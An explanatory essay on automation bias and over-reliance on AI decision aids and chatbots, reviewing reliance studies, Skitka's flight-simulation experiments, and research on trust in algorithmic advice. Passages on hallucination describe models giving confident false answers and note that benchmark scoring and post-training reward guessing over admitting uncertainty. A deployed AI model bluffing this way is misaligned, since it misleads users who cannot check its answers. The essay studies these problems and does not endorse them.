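# Automation bias and the gap between narrow competence and common sense in AI systems

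## Decision aids, language models and what it means to rely on them

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing the available information oneself. It does damage mainly when systems make errors where people don't expect them, as AI systems often do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes systems that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, when leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in an image. Some failures on easy-looking questions are failures of common sense, the everyday knowledge about things, people and purposes that speakers leave unstated. Automation bias and the uneven competence of AI systems have separate research literatures, but both matter whenever a person has to decide what to do with a machine's answer.

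A decision aid is any automated system that gives a person an alert, a recommendation or an answer to act on. Examples include a cockpit warning of an engine fire, a program that names a disease from a list of symptoms, and a chatbot that a traveller asks about visa documents. The person still makes the decision in each case, such as whether to shut down the engine, but some people have more information to check the aid against than others. The pilot has other instruments and the doctor has the patient in the room, while the traveller may have nothing except the chatbot's answer. The same chatbot would also have answered a question about tax law or knitting.

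People can over-rely on such aids by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on them by rejecting correct advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, gives examples of both problems. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undercut their benefits.

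### How a language model produces an answer

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train to predict text and then tune to answer questions and follow instructions. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers over billions or trillions of examples so that the model assigns high probability to the text that actually comes next. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks a likely token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not look the answer up unless the developer has connected the model to a search tool or a database. The same learned patterns of wording produce both true and false sentences, so both read equally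 well. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen a single, well-formed date and missed the inconsistency.

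Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation for false output. They compare writing a valid sentence with the easier task of sorting sentences into valid and invalid, and prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a date that the training text mentions only once is very hard to sort. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That bound applies to the model at the end of pre-training, and post-training could in principle teach it to output "I don't know" instead. But the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, so post-training can instead encourage confident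 answers.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. However, their prose does not reliably convey that uncertainty. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, and that readers may mistake this fluency for reliability.

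### Four outcomes of taking advice

Relying on an aid means acting on its output. An experimenter can observe this if there is a record of what the person would have done without the advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adopted a procedure from research on human advisers in which the participant answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. When either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both, there are four possible outcomes.

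Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, applied the scheme to a medical task. Their 46 participants, who were not doctors, read the symptoms of fictitious patients and chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever, with a screening tool to advise them. Take a patient who in fact has dengue:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
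| Dengue (right) | Influenza (wrong) | Dengue | Correct self-reliance |
| Dengue (right) | Influenza (wrong) | Influenza | Over-reliance |
| Influenza (wrong) | Dengue (right) | Dengue | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Influenza (wrong) | Dengue (right) | Influenza | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

The table yields two rates. The first is how often people kept their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. The second is how often they switched when they began wrong and the advice was right. Someone who could perfectly tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and acted on the difference, would score 100% on both. Researchers usually use "appropriate reliance" to mean this ability, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) warns that the literature does not define the term well.

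It takes both rates to see what is going on, and the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is a good illustration. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received bare advice, with no explanation attached, held on to a right answer against wrong advice 71.87% of the time, and switched from a wrong answer to right advice 29.59% of the time. The first figure looks like good judgment, and the researchers read it as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. That reading seems too generous. Holding on 71.87% of the time means switching to the wrong answer the other 28.13%, so these participants gave up their first answer at almost the same rate whether the advice was right or wrong. They were stubborn more than they were discerning. Their accuracy was 55.50% before the advice and 53.94% after it. (Half of the advice was wrong by design, so the figures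 say little about how people would fare with a better aid.)

### When person and machine already agree

The table omits the case where the participant first answers dengue, the aid also advises dengue, and the final answer is dengue. The participant may have studied the advice and found it sound, ignored it, or been about to change her mind until it reassured her. The record is the same in each case, so von Felten and colleagues hold that nobody can infer reliance from it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise restricts its measure of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement.

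Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten scored reliance with an older method that uses only the advice and the final answer. This method can credit people with accepting advice they never saw. Suppose an aid answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a participant who never looks at its advice happens to know those same 90 answers. The method would credit her with accepting correct advice all 90 times.

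Another drawback is that the four outcomes leave out cases where the doctor and the aid agree. If a doctor wrongly suspects influenza and the aid's output is also influenza, the advice may well reinforce the mistake. The four outcomes also omit cases where both are wrong in different ways, such as when one diagnosis is a cold and the other is influenza, but the patient has dengue.

A more serious worry is that experiments often ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies out of 22 that did this. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the person can make her own prediction and that she consults the advice before deciding. Requiring a first answer keeps participants from relying on the advice alone, but such reliance is a large part of automation bias. Nobody makes people answer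 first outside the laboratory, so these experiments may understate over-reliance in ordinary use.

Conversation with a chatbot fits the scheme even less well, because an answer may be partly right and a task may run over many exchanges. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and checked how much of it ended up in users' finished work. Their 77 participants took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers also logged clicks and keystrokes, since the finished work doesn't show whether a user had reasons to accept an answer or accepted it blindly. Users who relied too heavily on the chatbot tended to copy and paste often and to skip the task instructions at the start. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up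 question, but still accepted the misinformation.

### Trust is an attitude

Lee and See distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it, though everyday speech treats the two as the same. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which trust guides but does not fully determine. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot but not use it because she lacks the time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

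People can also rely on a source they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice because it still looks like the best option available. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people accepted advice from AI systems despite reservations about them.

In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated readiness to rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), but accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. A survey in which most people say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they check what chatbots tell them.

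### What a benchmark score says about one answer

People deciding whether to rely on an LLM will eventually come across a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. A score of 95% describes the model's performance on that set. It would also be a fair estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right if the user's question were drawn at random from that set and the user knew nothing else about the question.

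Two models with the same test score can differ greatly in usefulness, because users don't ask a random sample of questions. Suppose each model misses 50 questions out of 1,000. The first model's misses are scattered over every topic, while the second misses all 50 questions about children's drug doses. For a nurse on a children's ward, the second model is close to useless. Schemmer and colleagues explain that the pattern of errors also affects how people should rely on advice. If errors are random, nobody can pick out the bad advice, so the best policy is to follow whichever of the person and the machine is better on average. Judging advice case by case helps only when errors are systematic, because a person might then learn the pattern.

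The usual scoring rule also hides how often a model gives false answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose Model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and outputs "I don't know" for the rest. Model B gets the same 80 right, guesses at the other 20 and gets four of them right. Model B scores 84 against 80, so a buyer who goes by the score picks Model B, even though it gave 16 false answers and Model A gave none.

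Scores remain useful for comparing models on one kind of question, but Bengio and colleagues report that results from tests before release often seem to overstate a system's usefulness in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. They also distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A score for the model alone may be too high or too low for the product people use.

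### Errors that get through

A wrong answer that nobody acts on does no harm of the kind at issue here, and a credulous user comes to no harm from an aid that happens to be right. Harm takes a wrong output and a person who accepts it. The share of all cases in which that happens is a product:

errors that get through = (share of the aid's answers that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers that the user fails to catch)

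Suppose an aid is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half of the errors. Of 100 answers, ten are wrong and five of those get through. If a new aid is wrong only 5% of the time, but the user is impressed and stops checking, five wrong answers still get through. The people who depend on the outcome are no better off, even though the new aid makes half as many errors.

Users may catch fewer than half of an aid's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on advice that combined several kinds of input, in which participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. Catch rates surely vary with the task and the user. But at a catch rate of 40%, users of the aid that is wrong 10% of the time would still accept wrong advice 6% of the time, so a replacement whose users do not check it at all must be wrong less than 6%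 of the time to be an improvement.

The product leaves out under-reliance. The careful user of the first aid sees 90 correct answers in every 100. If her suspicion leads her to replace five of those with wrong ones, she ends up with ten errors, as many as if she had accepted everything. The product also treats its two factors as independent, which simplifies the arithmetic but is probably not true of people. A garbled answer is easier to catch than a fluent one, and a user who has just seen fifty right answers in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully.

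## Automation bias: errors of omission and commission

Research on automation bias developed in aviation, where in the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how flight crews behaved once computers had taken over much of the work of monitoring the aircraft. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers defined automation bias as errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). The heuristic, or effort-saving rule of thumb, is roughly to assume that there is a problem when the computer reports one and no problem when it doesn't.

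Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, if an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude and no alert sounds, the pilot might not look at the altimeter, which shows the drift. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a message on the screen warns of a fire.

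### What the definition leaves out

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the aid. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. This condition seems right for cockpits, where pilots can quickly check the other instruments. It is harder to apply to someone who asks a chatbot about visa documents and could have found the embassy's website in two minutes, because nobody has settled how hard evidence can be to find and still count as available.

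Many researchers now use the term more loosely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This definition covers commission errors well, but it is an awkward fit for omission errors, because an aid that fails to detect a problem makes no recommendation.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically when other tasks compete for attention. It describes how someone watches a system, whereas Mosier and Skitka define automation bias by the errors that follow. An operator can be complacent for a whole shift without making an error if nothing goes wrong.

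People also overlook things without a computer, so one can blame an aid for a pilot missing a gauge only after finding out how often pilots without the aid miss it. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an error is not automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable workload. They discuss evidence that analysts in the Israel Defense Forces sometimes spent only seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed during the Gaza war. They argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not from automation bias. That puts the responsibility on whoever set the pace, but time pressure varies by degree, so any cut-off for an unreasonable workload will be somewhat arbitrary.

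Automation bias lies in how a person uses a system, unlike algorithmic bias, which is unfairness in the system's outputs, such as a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men. A recruiter who accepts the program's ranking without reading the applications shows automation bias even if the ranking is fair. If the ranking is unfair, she also misses the chance to correct it.

### Eighty students and a fallible aid

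Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, described five studies. The first compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds on a desktop computer. In one quarter of the screen, they used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, a symbol moved across a map, and they pressed a button each time it passed a marker. A third held gauges. Students had to press the matching button when a gauge entered its red zone, or a reset button when three did so together. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing.

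The last quarter of the screen was for the decision aid. Half of the students had the aid, which announced events and told them which button to press. The other half used only the map and gauges. Over the eight flights there were 100 events, and the aid handled 88 of them correctly. It gave no message for six, and for another six it displayed a wrong directive, such as to press a different button when the gauges called for a reset. It was therefore about 94% reliable both at announcing events and in the directives it gave. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right. They all recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

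Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while unaided students missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the gap. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 46% followed at least five.

The discussion in Skitka's NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but they missed 2.44 of the six, so the correct figure is 59%. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000), a trade-press account of the 1999 journal version, gives a matching miss rate of 41%. It gives 65% as the rate at which students followed wrong directives, which matches 3.92 out of six. The NASA report most likely gives this commission rate as the accuracy rate by mistake.

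Aviation Today thought the results should "set off alarm bells", but its account leaves out that the aided students did better overall. Skitka's averages make it possible to work out where they gained and where they lost:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
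| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

(The unaided figure for the wrong directives comes from subtraction. On the unannounced events Skitka counted any response, right or wrong, as noticing the event, which flatters both groups a little.)

The aid was therefore worth having, at least if all errors are equally serious. At these rates, the benefit would disappear once the aid failed on about one event in five, assuming people kept relying on it as much as before. In a real aircraft, however, a missed engine fire matters far more than a late position report.

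The aided students scored 88.67, only slightly more than the 88 a student would have scored by obeying the aid perfectly and never looking at a gauge, even though they had infallible gauges to check. Unaided students made almost no errors on the twelve events where the aid failed. A student who used the aid's messages and also watched the gauges as closely as the unaided students did could have scored close to 100.

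### Doubting the aid and following it anyway

The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they estimated that it had announced 81.35% of events and that 81.89% of its directives had been right, when both figures were about 94%. They believed it failed nearly one time in five, yet they still left much of the monitoring to it. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A warning that an aid makes mistakes may change people's trust in it without much changing their reliance on it.

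Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer omission errors (r = −0.35) and fewer commission errors (r = −0.44). Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the signs in her table contradict this. Students were asked how often the aid had failed, so a higher answer meant they thought it less reliable. Skitka seems to have reversed the scale when describing the result.

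Other answers correlated more strongly with errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). The belief that the aid made their responses more accurate had similar correlations, 0.44 and 0.59. The students filled in the questionnaire after the last flight, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Following the aid during the flights may well have led them to conclude afterwards that it was responsible for watching the gauges.

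The attention the students saved did not make their joystick tracking any better than the unaided group's. They also rated the work as equally difficult and said they had put in as much effort.

### A second crew member

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. In her second study, Skitka had 48 students fly the simulation alone and another 96 fly it in pairs. One member of each pair held the joystick and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the screen and worked on 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

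Taking all the crews together, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each. The pairs did no better than the students who flew alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in the published version of the study, report that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error. (The one measure that made a difference was training about the errors themselves, and it reduced only commission errors.)

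An average of 1.85 misses in six is a miss rate of 31%. If two people each missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events in six. With 48 crews of each kind and a standard deviation of 1.81, a drop from 1.85 to 0.6 would almost certainly have shown up, though a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

The two students' failures were not independent, because both were reading the same aid, and when it gave no message neither had a prompt to look at the gauges. Skitka also points to earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In one experiment, groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The second student was also busy with arithmetic. A co-pilot who only had to watch might have caught more, but real co-pilots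 have other tasks too.

### Did they look at the gauges?

A student who follows a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauges, or may have seen that they conflicted with the directive and trusted the computer anyway. Skitka recorded which buttons the students pressed but not where they looked, so the simulation could not distinguish these cases. The difference matters for preventing such errors, because putting the gauges where people will see them helps someone who never looked but not someone who saw them and trusted the computer more.

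Skitka therefore wrote scenarios that gave people the information they would otherwise have had to look for. In the first, 70 students imagined flying an airliner with two engines. They hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times. Each time, Skitka told them how reliable the computer was (90%, 80% or 50%), how reliable the gauges were (the same three levels) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

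She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the design treated the two sources symmetrically, an average above zero would mean a preference for the computer. The average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, the group showed no significant preference for either.

The individual scores, though, formed two humps, at about +0.33 and −0.33, rather than clustering around zero. Skitka read this as a sign that some people consistently lean towards computers and others towards gauges. A simpler explanation is that students followed the more reliable source and showed a preference only when the two were equally reliable, as they were in six of the 18 choices. If a student picks the computer in every tie, her twelve other choices cancel out and her six ties each count +1, so her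 score is 6/18, or 0.33. A student who always picks the gauges in a tie scores −0.33. If this explains the two humps, the students' leaning affected only the choices where it could do no harm.

### A preference for doing something

The airliner scenario offered a choice between two actions. But in the simulation, the aid wrongly directed students to act, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or doing something else. People might follow such directives because they prefer acting to waiting, regardless of which source recommends action. Skitka tested this with two more scenarios, in which one source indicated a problem and the other indicated none.

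In one of them, 69 students imagined driving home at night in a car with an on-board computer. For half of them, the computer warned that the engine was overheating while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating while the computer indicated no problem. The average score was −0.01, so again the students had no overall preference for the computer. They tended to stop the car when either source warned of overheating, even if the other source was more reliable. This tendency appeared in a safe neighbourhood but disappeared when stopping meant getting stuck in a dangerous one.

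The pattern is especially clear in the last scenario, which put 61 students in charge of a nuclear reactor. When the computer recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges showed nothing wrong, the average score was +0.36, so about 68% of choices followed the computer. When the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed and the computer reported no fault, the average was −0.38, so about 69% of choices followed the gauges. Students preferred to shut the reactor down, almost regardless of which source indicated it. The preference was stronger when a failure to act could have released radioactivity.

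Some of the commission errors in the simulation may therefore have had little to do with computers. If the gauges had prompted the students to act and the computer had wrongly shown that nothing was the matter, the students might have made fewer errors. Skitka recommended testing the preference for action in a flight simulation. Omission errors don't raise the same doubt, because an aid that gives no message doesn't prompt anyone to act.

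### How strong the inference is

Skitka concluded that people in the simulation had failed to check the gauges. When she put the computer's output and the gauge readings side by side, people no longer had to look for the readings, and the bias disappeared. On this view, omission and commission errors both happen because people stop gathering information too early. In omission errors they stop because there was no alert, and in commission errors they stop because there was one.

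The inference is good but indirect, because the written scenarios did more than make the gauges visible. They also gave exact percentages for both sources, removed the joystick task and the ten-second limit, and stated that the two sources disagreed. This left the students with a small probability problem. Their success makes a fixed prejudice in favour of computers unlikely. It shows that people can weigh a computer against a gauge fairly when someone sets out the problem for them, but not what the students in the simulation had looked at.

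There is also contrary evidence in earlier work by Skitka and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues mention. People in that work had all the relevant data within easy reach, yet the belief that computers make better decisions still strongly predicted whether they would follow a recommendation that the data contradicted. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not consult the contradicting data, from strong automation bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. Skitka's simulation and scenarios support the weak form, but they do not rule out the strong form in other settings, or an intermediate form in which a person looks at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

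### Attention as the common cause

Automation bias resembles complacency if the problem is a failure to look. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they are overlapping results of the same process, in which attention is central. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and the operator neglects the automated task because it seems to need less. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias also depends on where attention goes, though researchers had usually treated it as a flaw in decision-making.

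Parasuraman and Manzey, as quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues, hold that both phenomena are conscious or unconscious responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". Bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when it gives no confidence level for each case. Workload, time pressure and the way an organisation assigns accountability also affect it. The bias can easily reinforce itself, because someone who checks less finds fewer of the aid's errors and then has even less reason to check.

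Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for events that rarely happen. They also lose skills they no longer practise, so they are least prepared when they have to take over the hardest cases.

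Two findings fit the attentional account less well. If Skitka's aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and it did not. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Perhaps people limit their effort even when they have attention to spare. That would be compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that attention matters, but it would make competition between tasks less essential to the explanation.

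### Pilots and other professionals

The error rates of 41% and 65% in Skitka's simulation are a poor guide to how often pilots make these errors. The participants were students who had two five-minute practice sessions, and nobody's life depended on them. Their aid failed on 12 of 100 events within about an hour, far more often than anyone would tolerate in an airliner's alerting system. Pilots' training and strong interest in landing safely should make these errors less common, but their reliable equipment should make them more common, because a check almost never turns anything up.

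But pilots do make these errors. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system displayed a false fire message, nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own standard, then, the shutdown was a mistake and not a sensible precaution.

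Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) ran an earlier simulation with a comparison group. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, an automated checklist wrongly advised crews to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied despite the cockpit indicators. Of those who used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Skitka modelled her airliner scenario on this incident, but the students who read it, with both sources and their reliability set out in front of them, judged the evidence quite rationally. The people and procedures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results are what one would expect if the difficulty lies in gathering the evidence during a flight.

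Asking pilots what they checked may not reveal much. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot may sincerely report that she confirmed an alert against her instruments when they showed nothing to confirm it. An investigator who relies on such reports will underestimate automation bias.

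The same researchers tried to make some pilots more careful by telling them they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they reanalyzed the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in the study were more susceptible to omission errors.

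Experience seems to have the opposite effect on radiologists. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong AI recommendations significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience when they read mammograms, but the less experienced were more likely to follow the AI. Perhaps radiologists get better at reading images over a long career, while pilots learn that their equipment works. This explanation is speculative, and two studies in different professions aren't enough to confirm it.

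Skitka's explanation also may not fully explain errors in reading mammograms. The radiologist has the evidence against a wrong recommendation on her screen as she decides. She may search the image less thoroughly once she has seen the AI's answer, which would still be a failure of attention. But a mammogram needs more interpretation than a gauge in its red zone, and a confident recommendation can change how an ambiguous shadow looks to her. Jovchevski and colleagues give a starker case from the 2003 Iraq War, when the US Army's Patriot missile system classified a British and an American aircraft as threats, its operators acted on the classification, and three aircrew died. Investigators later found that the operators had noticed errors on some of the displays but followed the system anyway.

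## Why people take machine output as objective and authoritative

The Patriot case suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain automation bias. Some people seem to trust a machine's output more than they would trust the same output from a person. The four main explanations are that machines have no interests of their own, calculation has prestige, fluent answers are persuasive, and organisations make it easier to follow a machine than to overrule it.

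### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether a label alone changes how people use advice. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise the guess. Some were told that this was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

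The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and settles on 153 has moved half the distance to the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.5. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. Participants also gave more weight to advice labeled as algorithmic when they forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation.

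Even when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, people moved their estimates less than halfway toward it. The advice was close to the actual weight of the man in the photograph, 164 pounds, so those who moved further made more accurate estimates. The experiment shows that people rely more on advice they think comes from a machine, but it doesn't show that they rely on it too much.

### A machine has nothing to gain

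S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, gave the name "machine heuristic" to the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. People assume that a machine's output is impartial because machines have no feelings or interests, while a human adviser may have favourites or want to sell something. Sundar and Kim tested the idea in 2019 with an airline booking. Participants were more likely to give their credit card details to a machine agent, which has no personal use for them, than to a human one. Those who already believed in the heuristic were especially willing to do so.

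The idea that people trust machines for being unlike humans fits the dating experiment less well. Having no feelings shouldn't make a machine better at predicting attraction, yet labelling advice as coming from an algorithm raised the weight people gave it by 0.12, nearly as much as the 0.15 increase when they guessed body weight. Chatbots are also hard to explain this way, because talking like a person ought to reduce that trust. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people expected human-like interfaces to be better than machine-like ones at tasks suited to human intelligence.

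### Numbers and fixed procedure

Historians of science offer an older explanation. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules especially when outsiders distrust them. If an engineer recommends a dam on his professional judgment, people may suspect that someone influenced him, but a cost-benefit calculation under published rules seems as though it would give the same result whoever did it. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described a related ideal in nineteenth-century science, which they called mechanical objectivity. Scientists were supposed to let an instrument or procedure produce the image and resist tidying it up, so a photograph of a flawed specimen was better than a drawing of a perfect one.

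On this view, people treat a result as authoritative because nobody seems to have used judgment to produce it. A clerk who follows a rulebook exactly would earn the same trust, even though she has feelings and interests.

Some of the evidence from Logg and colleagues favours this explanation over the machine heuristic. They asked 226 people to define an algorithm. About 42% described mathematics or calculation, 26% a step-by-step procedure, and 14% logic or a formula. None of these categories concerns a lack of feelings, though defining an algorithm isn't the same as giving a reason to trust it. A general awe of numbers can't explain the photograph experiment, because both groups received the same number. The label must have mattered because of what it suggested about how somebody had arrived at that number. People who scored higher on a numeracy test also gave the algorithm's advice more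 weight (r = 0.21), so the people impressed by calculation do not seem to be mainly those who cannot follow it.

The explanation doesn't obviously cover chatbots, which reply in prose and show no calculation. Their output is also less repeatable than a formula's. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. But users may not know that a chatbot's answers can vary. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 university students use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in a web browser. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as Copilot's sources had not changed. These users may have trusted the chatbot as they would a fixed procedure.

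They also believed that the wording of a question mattered, and they often blamed their own prompts when Copilot failed to return what they wanted. A user who blames her own wording for a bad answer has little reason to trust the system less next time.

### Fluent answers and attached reasons

People may also judge an answer by how it reads. A long answer in confident prose, with reasons attached, resembles the work of someone who knows the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how attached reasons affect people who cannot easily check the answer. They gave high school graduates problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

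The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. Another also saw its reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models generate before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The remaining two groups saw an explanation written after the answer. For one group it argued only for the answer, and for the other it argued both for and against it.

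| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points, which could easily be chance with only about 100 judgments behind each figure. The seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers among people who saw arguments on both sides could also easily be chance, so it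 is weak evidence for a remedy.

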